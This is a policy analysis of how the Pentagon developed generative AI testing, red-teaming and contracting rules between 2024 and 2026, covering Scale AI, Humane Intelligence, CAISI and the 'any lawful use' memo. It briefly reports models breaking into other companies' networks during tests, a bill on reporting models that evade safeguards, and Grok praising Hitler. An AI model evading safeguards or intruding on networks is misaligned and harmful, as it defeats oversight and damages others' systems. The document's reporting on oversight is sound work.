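The CDAO presented the toolkit as a way to speed up adoption and control risk. Plumb said in the announcement that turning the rules into a toolkit would help ensure that new capabilities "can be rapidly deployed". Breaking Defense (2024) took that day's events, including the launch of the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, to mean that the CDAO now considered generative AI "adequately understood and sufficiently safeguarded to deploy". The office's own documents were more cautious. The task force's summary recommended that the CDAO "continue to build and harmonize" the guidelines and guardrails with the Pentagon's policy office.

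The CDAO also promised to update the Generative AI Toolkit regularly and to merge it into the web version of the older Responsible AI Toolkit "in the near future". In July 2026 its website still offered the Responsible AI Toolkit and described it as voluntary. It is unclear whether the office kept those promises, or whether it revised or withdrew the Generative AI Toolkit after the January 2026 order to realign existing guidance. The website is poor evidence either way, because an office can stop using a voluntary guide without taking it down. The 2025 public affairs instruction is the latest clear sign that the guardrails memo was in force.

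## Who shaped the Pentagon's tests of language models

The Pentagon wrote its own general procedures for testing AI, then brought in outside organizations to help apply them to language models. The best documented of these are Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, and Humane Intelligence, a nonprofit that recruits people to look for flaws in AI systems. Both were Pentagon suppliers or contractors, but neither is a frontier developer. Frontier developers contributed mainly by letting government testers use their models, mostly through the Commerce Department.

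### The Pentagon's own procedures

The CDAO (2024) announced its testing frameworks for AI on May 20, 2024. They divide the work into four parts:

- Model testing covers the AI model by itself, including its data and algorithms.
- Human systems integration covers how well people can work with the model.
- Systems integration covers whether the model works inside a larger system.
- Operational testing covers whether the whole system does its job in realistic conditions.

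The frameworks apply to AI in general, and their division into four parts follows the way militaries test other equipment. The division also predates the CDAO's work with Scale. It already appears in the CDAO's slide deck *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), dated February 2024, the same month Scale announced its contract. The slides describe an audience of "working-level testers", and the aim was to get people with no machine learning expertise 80 to 90 percent of the way to a solution.

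The frameworks are guidance for testers rather than orders. The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which checks whether weapons and other systems work under realistic conditions, wrote a more formal text, Manual 5000.101 (DOD, 2024). The manual, effective December 9, 2024, set procedures for operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The office's director approved it, citing authority from Directive 3000.09 and another Pentagon directive. Companies may have commented informally, but no public information about the manual's origin points to company involvement.

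So the basic structure came from inside the Pentagon, but it left the practical problem of how to score a language model's output.

### Scale AI's test questions

An image classifier is fairly easy to mark, because a picture either shows a tank or it doesn't. A language model can answer the same question in five different ways, all of them roughly accurate, and small differences in wording may change the meaning. In February 2024 the CDAO gave Scale a one-year contract to help with this. DefenseScoop's *Scale AI to set the Pentagon's path* (2024) described the plan, which went roughly as follows:

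1. Pentagon insiders help write prompts and good answers to them, on subjects that matter to the military.
2. Several layers of reviewers check that each answer is as good as one would expect from a person in the military.
3. Scale holds these pairs back as a "holdout dataset", to use as a test of models rather than as training material.
4. Testers run existing models on the prompts and judge the responses against the approved answers.
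5. The results go into model cards, so that a program office can see where a model does well and where it will probably fail.

Scale's example of a military task was organizing the findings from after-action reports, the reviews that units write after an operation or exercise. The CDAO wanted to automate as much of the testing as possible to get a baseline for each new model soon after its release. The models would eventually alert officials when they strayed outside the subjects the tests had covered.

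It is hard to say how much of this was Scale's idea. Scale made the announcement, and early coverage leaned on its account. According to an editor's note, C4ISRNET's *Scale AI to evaluate large language models for Pentagon* (2024) was changed the same day to describe the company's tasks more accurately. In the amended story, Scale's role is to "help" the department test. Scale AI's own press release also described the testing strategy as the CDAO's. In it, the company promised to develop benchmark tests for Pentagon uses, build them into its testing platform and "support" that strategy.

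The four tracing tests fit this case awkwardly because they are designed for a company that asks for a rule. Scale did not need to ask for one, since the CDAO was paying it to write test material. Scale clearly had access, and both the contract and the company's statement connect it to the work. But neither Scale nor the CDAO appears to have published the datasets or a finished framework, so outsiders cannot compare them with later Pentagon guidance. The mention of model cards does little to show Scale's influence, because they were already common in the industry.

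Frontier developers may also have influenced the tests indirectly through Scale. It called itself the leading testing partner of frontier AI companies, and its clients included OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft. Scale could have used methods it developed for those clients in its work for the Pentagon. It also had a commercial reason not to embarrass them, though there is no evidence that it made any test easier for them.

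### The June 2024 request for information

On March 22, 2024, a month after Scale started, CDAO officials told a House subcommittee that they would publish a "maturity model" for generative AI in June, according to Breaking Defense's *Useful or dangerous Pentagon maturity model for generative AI coming in June* (2024). The CDAO had asked companies to propose such a readiness scale the previous November. It is unclear whether the office ever published one.

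On June 19 the CDAO issued a request for information on testing and assuring foundation models, the large general-purpose models that other AI products run on. According to Perez, writing for MeriTalk, the CDAO asked each respondent to identify a gap in the Pentagon's ability to test these models, show that the gap was real, explain how it held back adoption, and propose a solution. The CDAO offered no contracts but planned to use the answers to set "the requirements and direction" of future investments.

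That format let a company identify the problem that its own product solved and supply the evidence for it, and the CDAO could then base a requirement on the company's answer. This gave suppliers a more direct way to influence policy than the 2023 consultations did, at least on testing. But the replies don't appear to be public, and no later requirement cites one.

Replies were due by July 13, and the CDAO issued its guardrails memo on July 12, so the replies can have had little or no effect on the memo. They did arrive early enough to influence the December toolkit.

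### Crowdsourced red teaming with Humane Intelligence

The CDAO also had a program, Crowdsourced AI Red-Teaming (CAIRT), that used large groups of outsiders and staff for red teaming. It began with a "bias bounty", in which the CDAO offered rewards for finding problems in language models. The bounty ran from January 29 to February 27, 2024, and aimed to find unknown risks, according to Akin Gump's *CDAO Launches First DOD AI Bias Bounty* (2024). Fox reports in *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets* that the exercise started with open-source chatbots.

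The larger exercise, a pilot run with Humane Intelligence, was on military medicine. More than 200 people took part, including clinicians and healthcare analysts from the Defense Health Agency, the military's medical university and the armed services. They volunteered after an announcement within the military health system and tested three well-known language models on two tasks, summarizing clinical notes and answering medical questions as an advisory chatbot. To protect patients' privacy, participants invented cases instead of using real records.

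The Pentagon announced the results on January 2, 2025. Participants had reported more than 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases, about four per person. DefenseScoop asked what these were, and a spokesperson would say only that they included demographic bias that could affect the military's healthcare system (*Via genAI pilot, CDAO exposes ‘biases’*, 2025). The figure is hard to interpret because the findings were potential problems of unknown severity, and the Pentagon did not break them down by model or say how many conversations produced them.

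The organizers also hid the models' identities so that participants' opinions of particular companies wouldn't affect the results. This means the public can't tell whether any of the four frontier developers made the models or helped with the test.

The CDAO planned to turn the findings into benchmark datasets for judging "future vendors and tools", and it was writing a playbook so that other parts of the Pentagon could run similar exercises. Matthew Johnson, the program's lead, called the work a "pathfinder" that would shape later research and assurance. If the CDAO followed through, this is probably the best example of an outside organization's practice entering Pentagon testing. The Pentagon and Humane Intelligence announced the work jointly, so the contractor is not the only source for the attribution. However, the practice is a way of organizing people, and the military's own clinicians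 wrote the cases and found the faults. Pentagon insiders were likewise due to supply much of the material for Scale's datasets.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* urged the CDAO to go beyond "current vendor-led pilot programs" and set up a formal benchmarking initiative. Its proposals included standard safety thresholds at the time of purchase and a shared repository of benchmarks.

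### What the frontier developers contributed

In August 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed research and testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST. The Pentagon was not a party to these agreements, but it gained a way to take part in the institute's work that November, when the institute set up the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists the CDAO and the National Security Agency (NSA), which is part of the Pentagon, among the taskforce's first members.

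The task force's members were to develop new tests and benchmarks together and run joint red-teaming exercises, on subjects from nuclear and biological security to conventional military capabilities. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. The task force continued under CAISI, and by May 2026 it included participants from more than 10 agencies.

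MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI* reported that CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on May 5, 2026, and had by then renegotiated its two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI had also completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that developers often provide versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. These versions are useful because when a model refuses to discuss nerve agents, testers can confirm that the refusal works but can't measure how much information the model could provide. Only the developer can readily supply a version that answers.

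Officials from across government may join these evaluations and give feedback through the task force, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. The developers therefore made possible a kind of test that the Pentagon could not easily have run alone, but that is different from choosing what the test measures or what counts as a pass. NIST credits the task force's members with developing the methods, and no public document shows the Pentagon adopting a developer's benchmark.

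The tests also measure something different from what the Pentagon wants to know. CAISI's national security work is largely about whether a model has dangerous capabilities, for example in hacking or biology. A commander who wants to use a model to draft orders needs to know whether it makes things up, and a model could pass a test for either problem while failing a test for the other.

The companies also publish system cards, which are reports on the tests they ran on a model before release. System cards and the companies' red-teaming results can save the Pentagon work, but the companies choose what to test and report. The CDAO can compare them with results from its own red teaming. Johnson's division leads frontier AI red teaming for the whole department, according to *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, a short biography from the National Cryptologic Foundation. The biography does not mention whether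 the developers' methods influenced the division's.

### The vetting dispute of July 2025

When the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, DefenseScoop asked whether anyone had already tested the companies' models for military use. *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* quotes the emailed reply from a CDAO official, who wrote that the department "will assess both the opportunities and risks" of the models during prototyping and was already using "risk management practices throughout the technology lifecycle". The official did not describe any test from before the awards and would not say more when asked to clarify.

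Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had led the Pentagon's first joint AI center, called this a missed opportunity. He thought the CDAO should have committed to working with the companies on testing and red teaming. He was open to experiments but wanted more assurance before anyone relied on the models for intelligence analysis or operational plans. Such assurance, he believed, required both the companies' internal results and the government's own tests.

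Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argued that testing and risk assessment normally take much longer than it took to arrange the four awards. Based on the companies' published results, she judged that the models would probably not meet the usual defense thresholds for critical uses. She also stressed that an independent check of the maker's claims has always been a core requirement for military and safety-critical systems.

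The Pentagon's best defense is that these were agreements to build prototypes. Khlaaf accepted that some experimental projects can go without such tests, but did not think these qualified, because the Pentagon had announced them as a way to address "critical national security challenges". Experiments also carry risks. For instance, if the military trains a model further on sensitive data, outsiders may be able to extract some of that data from the model's answers.

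Her argument about timing holds only if the models had not been tested earlier, and the CDAO's answer does not rule out earlier testing. Government testers may well have examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI under the 2024 agreements. There is less reason to think they had examined models from Google and xAI, because CAISI announced its agreements with those companies 10 months after the awards. In any case, a test for dangerous capabilities would not have shown whether the models suited military work.

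The companies disclosed little about testing. OpenAI, Google and xAI did not respond to DefenseScoop. Anthropic gave no details of any testing with or for the Pentagon, but cited its "rigorous safety testing", an international certification for AI management, and public rankings on which its models did well at resisting manipulation and avoiding hallucination. It also confirmed that it does not share its model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Shanahan had said that the government could do "a lot more" with the weights than with ordinary access. Anthropic clearly did limit how deeply the Pentagon could test its models, though by withholding the weights rather than by changing a policy. The agreements required the companies to do some risk forecasting, but this can't replace a check by someone other than the seller.

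Khlaaf also cited xAI's chatbot Grok, which had recently praised Hitler after the company changed the chatbot's standing instructions. She argued that a developer can alter a model's behavior at any time. Test results from before such a change may therefore no longer hold.

People inside the Pentagon were also concerned about Grok. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Warren's office cited reports that the department's chief of responsible AI had circulated memos warning about Grok's safety, and had stepped down partly because he felt that safety had become "an afterthought". If the reports are right, the department went ahead despite objections from its own specialists.

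### The cut to the test office

According to Khlaaf, the Pentagon had recently halved the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which had written the manual on testing AI-enabled systems the previous December. The manual could stay in force, but fewer people would be there to apply it. Khlaaf took the cut as a signal that the Pentagon wanted faster adoption without the rigorous checks in place since the 1980s.

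The CDAO did not answer Khlaaf directly. Hegseth later gave, in effect, the department's position when he included test and evaluation among the barriers that the Pentagon would treat as "operational risks". Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* reports that he set up a team that can waive requirements not set by statute. Hegseth worries more about useful systems reaching troops late than about the faulty ones that concern Khlaaf.

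Faster testing benefits every company that sells AI to the military, but no public record shows a frontier developer asking for the cut to the test office. Hegseth's wish for speed is enough to explain the cut. In June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered standard methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation.

### Testing arrangements in 2026

During 2026 the NSA became much more prominent in testing frontier models. In April it was one of the few agencies with access to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was holding back because of the model's hacking abilities, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). CAISI also had access. Anthropic was by then openly in dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models, so access for testing evidently did not depend on agreement about use.

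On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities. The NSA's director consults other officials and then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The order also set up a separate, voluntary process for developers to give the government access to those models before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives August 1 as the deadline for both processes.

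The Federal Register text directs the agencies to design the voluntary framework "with AI developers". This is the clearest formal role developers have had in writing a testing arrangement involving the Pentagon. They have no such role in the benchmark, and the government has to share its assessments with them only "as appropriate". Breaking Defense quoted Christopher Koopman, head of the technology policy group the Abundance Institute, complaining that a company cannot see or contest the test that puts its model in the covered category.

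How the developers used their role is unknown. The White House finalized the framework in August but had not released it by September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In late August the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not say which companies were taking part, DiMolfetta reported in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). Developers would like the freedom to decline, but the joint design work can't be credited for it because the president's order had already made the framework voluntary.

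Meanwhile, the civilian side of the system became less open and less stable. A June letter from Senator Budd's office (2026) cited reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its test results. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months in the job. Having fewer published results will make it harder to find out whether a developer's comments changed a test.

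Some senators want to make part of the developers' cooperation compulsory. In October 2026 Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed a bill covering companies with Pentagon AI deals worth $100 million or more. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, listed its main requirements:

- Companies would report who has access to their model weights, and any past cases of a model evading safeguards or acting without being prompted.
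- They would certify at least every 90 days that this information was still accurate and complete.
- They would report national security incidents, such as the theft of model weights, within 72 hours of discovery.
- They would report serious vulnerabilities or worrying model behavior within seven days of finding that the problem was material.

The Pentagon would have 180 days after passage to write the regulations. These duties would help its testers know where to look for faults, but the information would still come from the companies.

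## The July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI

The agreements that the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025 required the companies to give feedback on its AI strategy as well as build prototypes. In Task Force Lima's time, such advice had been voluntary, and the public mostly doesn't know which companies gave it.

### Small payments and broad purposes

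The Department of Defense announced OpenAI's award first, in *Contracts For Jun. 16, 2025* (2025). A month later, the department's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* (2025) listed awards to Anthropic, Google Public Sector and AIQ Phase LLC, which by elimination must be xAI's contracting entity. The terms are the same in all four notices. Each agreement is valued at $200 million, but the Pentagon committed only $1,999,998 to each company at signing. Those commitments total about $8 million, or 1 percent of the agreements' combined value of $800 million.

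The Pentagon did not have to spend the rest. By the end of March 2026 it had still committed only about $2 million to OpenAI, according to HigherGov's *HQ08832590012*, a copy of the federal contract record, although it had extended the agreement by a year, to June 2027. (The public record may leave out some spending, particularly on classified work.)

Breaking Defense's *‘OpenAI For Government’ launches with $200M win from Pentagon CDAO* (2025) put even the full amount at only 2 percent of OpenAI's claimed annual revenue. The possibility of later work was probably a better commercial reason to sign. Federal law lets the Pentagon follow a successful prototype with a production contract, without a new competition, if the original award was competed. The federal record lists OpenAI's agreement as competed.

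The official notices describe the work as prototypes for "critical national security challenges" in both warfighting and "enterprise" functions, meaning the business side of the department. The CDAO (2025) announced that the companies would develop "agentic AI workflows", in which software carries out a series of steps with little supervision. *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* (Albon, 2025) points out that the Pentagon did not specify the missions. The contract papers that The Intercept later obtained give somewhat more detail, showing that in all four agreements the Pentagon hoped to refine the models for fields such as intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems.

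OpenAI described its agreement much more mildly. OpenAI (2025) gave as examples health care for service members and their families, the handling of acquisition data, and cyber defense. It added that all uses had to comply with its usage policies. An OpenAI official told Breaking Defense that these policies prohibited using its models to develop or use weapons. Anthropic also mentioned "strict usage policies" when it announced its award.

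Two of the four developers said publicly in 2025 that they had their own use limits, and OpenAI said explicitly that its limits covered the Pentagon's work. The Pentagon's notices and the CDAO's announcement do not mention these limits. The text of the agreements would determine whether the policies bound the Pentagon, and The Intercept's account quotes no clause from 2025 that settles it. The reference to autonomous systems doesn't prove OpenAI's description wrong, because the phrase can cover unarmed drones and software agents as well as weapons.

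### A contract outside the usual rules

All four are prototype "other transaction" agreements. (DefenseScoop described them as indefinite-delivery contracts, an ordinary type under which an agency orders work as needed, but the official notices contradict this.) Congress created this type of agreement in 1989 as a pilot program to attract partners that did not usually work with the military, such as universities. Its use grew from $1.8 billion in 2016 to more than $18 billion in 2024, according to federal auditors' figures cited in *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), a report for the Brennan Center for Justice.

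Toh and Ayoub list several ways in which these agreements differ from ordinary procurement:

- The company does not have to certify its costs and prices. In some ordinary contracts it must, so that the government can check whether it is paying too much.
- Laws that promote competition for government contracts do not apply, although an agency can still hold a competition.
- The company has more room to keep the intellectual property rights in technology that the government paid it to develop.

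In ordinary procurement, federal rules require contracting officers to deal with organizational conflicts of interest, such as when a company helps write the requirements for a contract it then hopes to win. Those rules don't automatically apply to other transactions, though the two sides can write similar terms into an agreement. The Intercept's account of these four agreements mentions no such term, but the reporters may not have found it notable, or the government may have redacted it.

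The agreements appealed to the Pentagon because of their speed, and the CDAO presented the awards as proof that its purchasing could keep up with the technology. Toh and Ayoub are more worried about what the government gives up in exchange, which, from the list above, seems to include some of its means of checking on a supplier.

### What the two sides agreed to share

The Intercept sued for the contract documents under the Freedom of Information Act, with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and received more than 400 pages, including the original agreements and later amendments. The government redacted them heavily, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. There is some doubt about which pages are final, since the Pentagon and OpenAI say a clause on "minimal refusal rates" came from a draft, as reported in The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for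 Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026).

The most important part for policy is an "information sharing" provision, which appears in all four agreements. It begins with what the Pentagon could give the companies:

- benchmark datasets for testing models on military tasks
- briefings on missions and threats, to inform what the companies developed and released
- information about applying their technology to operational problems
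- the department's plans and strategies for adopting AI in the future

The companies were approved to receive these things, but the Pentagon may have withheld some of them. The plans and strategies matter most here. A developer that sees a strategy before it is final can still try to change it, and doesn't have to guess what the drafters are thinking, as a company replying to a public notice does. The developer also learns what the Pentagon is likely to buy, which gives it an advantage over any competitor without such an agreement.

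In return, the companies were to provide access to their best language models and several kinds of advice:

1. Feedback on the Pentagon's strategies for adopting frontier AI.
2. Briefings on how well their models perform, on current and likely future applications, and on how they expect the technology to mature. Google was also to brief the Pentagon on how adversaries use AI, in both classified and unclassified settings.
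3. Tabletop exercises, in which the companies' engineers and policy experts would play through realistic situations with Pentagon staff.
4. Exercises in "risk forecasting" and "threat ideation", meaning predictions of the dangers that the companies' own future models might bring.
5. Training and seminars. Google, for instance, was to lead several on "responsible AI" deployment.

To illustrate how these could fit together, suppose the CDAO is drafting a plan to put AI agents into supply offices. It shows the draft to a developer and explains how the Army orders spare parts. The developer replies that security approvals take so long that each model is out of date when it arrives, and proposes a faster approval process. In a tabletop exercise, the developer's engineers and Pentagon planners work through a week in which an agent keeps ordering the wrong part. The developer then forecasts that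 its next model will be able to place orders for days without supervision, and recommends a spending limit. A CDAO official still decides which of these suggestions, if any, go into the plan.

In this example, the faster approvals would speed up adoption and the spending limit would be a safeguard. The agreements allow companies to recommend either, but the wording of the feedback duty favors faster adoption. According to The Intercept, the duty's stated purpose is to ensure that AI "can be delivered and scaled to meet the warfighter's needs." A company could have used its feedback to argue against a particular military use of AI, but the Pentagon was not asking for that.

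The risk forecasts and Google's seminars are closer to safeguards. Seminars in particular could affect practice without any rule change, because an officer who learns a way to check a model's output may keep using it. But their contents are not public, and The Intercept's account does not make clear how many Google has held.

### Whether the advice had any effect

The July 2025 agreements provide the clearest formal channel for advice on Pentagon AI policy in the public record, because the companies are known, their duty to advise is in writing, and the advice covers the department's strategy as well as technical questions. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at the University of Cambridge who studies AI and conflict, told The Intercept that it appeared to be the first time anyone had spelled out the extent of the collaboration "in explicit terms."

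But the duty to advise binds only the company. The Intercept's account mentions no requirement that the Pentagon adopt the feedback, answer it or keep a public record of it. A company could meet its obligation by giving a slide presentation that nobody acted on. The provision is therefore evidence only of access, though it is stronger evidence of access than anything from the Task Force Lima period.

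The Intercept does not connect the provision with any later policy text. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy is an obvious place to look for a connection, since it came out about six months after the awards and covered the subject the companies had to give feedback on.

Anthropic's experience is a strong reason not to assume that the channel gave developers much power over military uses. Anthropic was a paid adviser with the same information-sharing provision as the other three developers, but the Pentagon refused when it asked in 2026 for contractual bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. That was a negotiation over a new contract rather than feedback on a strategy, so Anthropic may still have had some success with advice on less contentious subjects.

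OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* mentions a later channel of this kind, a working group the Pentagon planned to form with leaders from the frontier developers, cloud companies and the department's own policy and operational staff. OpenAI expected it to discuss privacy and national security as well as new AI capabilities. Depending on who sets its agenda, the group might address how the department uses AI more directly than the 2025 provision does.

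### Technology executives in the Army Reserve

In mid-2025, the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels in a new unit, Detachment 201, to help guide the Army's AI strategy and advise soldiers on using AI. According to Toh and Ayoub, they were Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the data company Palantir, and executives from Meta, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, an AI start-up. Of the four companies with prototype agreements, only OpenAI had an executive in this first group.

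The Army responded to concerns about conflicts of interest by saying that the officers would not be involved in its contracts with companies. This addresses the most obvious conflict, in which an OpenAI executive helps choose OpenAI's product. Toh and Ayoub object that the officers' input could still lead the Army to use more of their companies' technology. An adviser who persuades the Army that every unit needs an AI assistant helps the companies that sell them, even if the adviser has no role in the contracts.

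The main federal conflict-of-interest law, a criminal statute that covers reserve officers on active duty, has a similar gap. It bars them from taking a substantial part in any "particular matter" in which they or their employer have a financial interest. That includes contracts but usually not broad policy that affects a large and varied group, so work on a general AI strategy for the Army may be allowed. A rule aimed only at the handful of frontier developers would be harder to classify.

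Officials who leave a company for a full-time government post usually have to do more to separate themselves from it than reserve officers, who generally keep their civilian jobs and remain tied to their employer's interests. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at the weapons company Anduril, became under secretary of the Army in September 2025. He said he would give up his remaining Anduril stock and stay out of most matters affecting the company's finances.

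The Army has continued the program despite the criticism. In June 2026 it commissioned three more executives (Sampson, 2026, *US Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into innovation unit*). *Big Tech execs join Army Reserve as conflict concerns grow* (Stan, 2026) reports that one came from the internet company Cloudflare, one came from the investment firm Sutter Hill and one used to work at Reddit, and that ethics watchdogs were asking about conflicts of interest. None came from a frontier developer. The Navy also wants to commission technology experts directly into its reserve (Harper, 2026, *Navy’s new innovation unit seen as key pipeline*).

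These commissions probably matter less to the Pentagon's generative AI policy than they appear to. An executive might well influence the Army's own procedures, but officials in the CDAO and the secretary's office have no particular reason to listen to a part-time Army officer.

xAI had a connection of another sort. Its owner, Elon Musk, had spent months inside the White House pushing to cut federal spending. By the time of the award he had fallen out with President Trump, who threatened to cancel the government contracts of Musk's companies, as Albon recounts. xAI got its agreement anyway. Critics could take that as a sign of lasting influence, but it fits at least as well with a CDAO that simply wanted every leading American developer.

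### Should developers judge the risks of their own models?

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, has criticized the duty to forecast risks. She told The Intercept that trusting companies to report the risks of their own products is a conflict of interest, and she would prefer that the Pentagon rely on independent assessments. In her view, the forecasts developers have published so far offer little evidence and are skewed toward risks that benefit the companies, such as an AI arms race or a speculative threat to human existence.

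Her point about skewed risks is that a developer may play down its product's faults, but it can also gain by exaggerating certain dangers. If the Pentagon believes that a rival country is about to build a decisive AI system, it has a reason to buy more from American developers, and quickly. A forecast full of alarming warnings could therefore still serve the company's interests, while leaving out mundane problems such as the current model misreading maintenance reports.

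Khlaaf also objects on democratic grounds. She told The Intercept that companies were gaining power over decisions in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations", including the guardrails on a state's own use of force. Her objection would apply to Anthropic's attempt to restrict military uses by contract, however well intended, as well as to a developer's offer to remove restrictions for profit.

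The Brennan Center report reaches a similar view by looking at procurement. Toh and Ayoub find that industry leaders have a growing role in policy on buying, testing and overseeing "the very technologies they have a financial stake in." Their best evidence comes from the Defense Innovation Unit, which asked its vendors to fill in responsible AI worksheets that later became one of the sources for the CDAO's toolkit. When the unit reviewed the results in 2022, it found that contractors tended to leave out sensitive information, and sometimes even basic details of how their algorithms worked. It also found that the Pentagon lacked the staff and tools to check compliance and was "dependent on vendors to self-monitor."

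In contract language quoted by The Intercept, the Pentagon justified the agreements by saying that frontier developers have advanced methods of forecasting risk and "a clear vision of the next wave" of the technology. It said their help would let the department "avoid strategic surprise" and reduce the risks of models about to appear. Anthropic similarly described its role as helping defense experts anticipate how adversaries might use AI.

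This is a good argument, though a limited one. A developer may have a model running internally for months before anyone outside can test it, and an independent assessor can't examine a model it doesn't know exists. If the next model will be much better at breaking into computer networks, the Pentagon would want to know early, and the developer is the one that can tell it. Khlaaf cites cases in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other companies' networks during tests. She takes them as a reason to doubt that these companies are fit to help build guardrails. But the public knows about the cases because the companies disclosed them, which is some evidence that developers will report embarrassing failures.

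The disagreement is partly about two different jobs. Only a developer is well placed to supply information about its coming model, but someone who does not profit from the sale should decide whether the risk is acceptable and whether the military should use the model for a given task. As far as The Intercept's account shows, the 2025 agreements call for the companies only to supply information, and no term that it quotes lets a company approve its own model for use.

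The critics worry that the first job can turn into the second if nobody checks the forecasts. That depends more on staffing than on contract wording, and the critics have the stronger argument here. After the cut to the operational test office, and with most posts in the responsible AI office vacant in early 2026, an official who received a developer's forecast may have had little else to rely on. The Defense Innovation Unit took its responsible AI guidelines off its website in 2025, and Toh and Ayoub could not determine whether anyone there still follows them.

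## The January 2026 AI strategy and the "any lawful use" rule

On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to adopt commercial AI much faster and to stop accepting suppliers' limits on lawful military uses. His memo, *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War* (Department of War, 2026), came out six months after Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to give feedback on the Pentagon's AI strategies. It was one of three memos on AI, data and innovation issued that day, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), and Hegseth followed them with a speech on January 12.

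### The orders in the memo

Hegseth described military AI as a race in which "speed wins". These orders matter most for suppliers:

- The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must put standard "any lawful use" language into any contract for AI services within 180 days, or by July 8, 2026.
- The Pentagon must use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications".
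- The CDAO must set benchmarks for "model objectivity" within 90 days, or by April 9.
- The CDAO must arrange with suppliers to field the latest models within 30 days of their public release.
- A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive requirements that do not come from a statute.
- The CDAO must bring all existing AI policy guidance into line with the memo. This order has no deadline.

The 30-day rule is probably hardest on the people who approve and test software. If a developer releases a model on June 1, the Pentagon has until July 1 to approve its security, test it, and check that tools built on the previous model still work. The developer may release another model a few months later. Automated tests like those Scale AI was hired to develop would fit this schedule, but trials with real users in realistic conditions mostly would not. Hegseth also made quick updates "a primary procurement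 criterion", so a supplier with a better model could lose to one that delivers sooner.

The board is under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, who also oversees the CDAO. Hegseth listed the "blockers" he wanted removed, including obstacles to data sharing, security approvals, testing, certification and contracting. Many of the Pentagon's AI safeguards, such as the 2024 manual on testing AI-enabled systems, are policy rather than statute. On its face, the waiver power could extend to the senior reviews of autonomous weapons under Directive 3000.09, though no public record shows the board waiving one. The Department of War memo does not require the board to publish its decisions, so outsiders may never learn which safeguards it has waived.

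The objectivity order comes under a heading about "clarifying" responsible AI. Hegseth wanted no models with "ideological 'tuning'" that interferes with truthful answers. To apply this, the CDAO would need a set of questions, an agreed scoring method, and a pass mark or ranking for buyers to use. The memo provides none of these and does not define what counts as ideological. For example, if a model adds a warning about civilian casualties to its answer on a bombing plan, officials might disagree about whether the warning is bias or accuracy.

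The order on existing guidance could affect many more documents. Under the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, staff are to minimize unintended bias, and the CDAO's toolkits help them do it. Hegseth did not repeal or mention the principles, but he wrote that diversity, equity and inclusion have no place in the department. The CDAO therefore has to decide which checks for bias are still acceptable.

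Hegseth's funding rule may matter as much for safeguards as his order on guidance. He wanted decisions about future resources to rest mainly on how much staff use an AI system and how it affects the mission. The Generative AI Toolkit has staff ask whether they need generative AI at all, and an office that often answers "no" will have low usage figures. Hegseth openly accepted the general trade-off, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

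### What "any lawful use" changes in a contract

Procurement law did not require the Pentagon to adopt this standard. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that a supplier may restrict the government's use of its product if both sides agree, and that the scope of the restrictions depends on the contract type and the negotiation. "Any lawful use" is therefore a bargaining position, which Hegseth made uniform across the department.

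Suppose a developer's usage policy forbids customers from using its model to choose targets, and an intelligence unit wants to use the model to rank targets. If the policy is part of the contract, the unit must negotiate an exception or find another model. Under an "any lawful use" clause, the unit may go ahead if the law allows it, and the developer cannot treat that as a breach of contract.

The unit would still have to obey the Constitution, statutes, the law of war and Pentagon policy, including Directive 3000.09 where it applies. But the clause removes a contractual use limit, which the Pentagon usually needs the developer's consent to change, while the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy without the developer.

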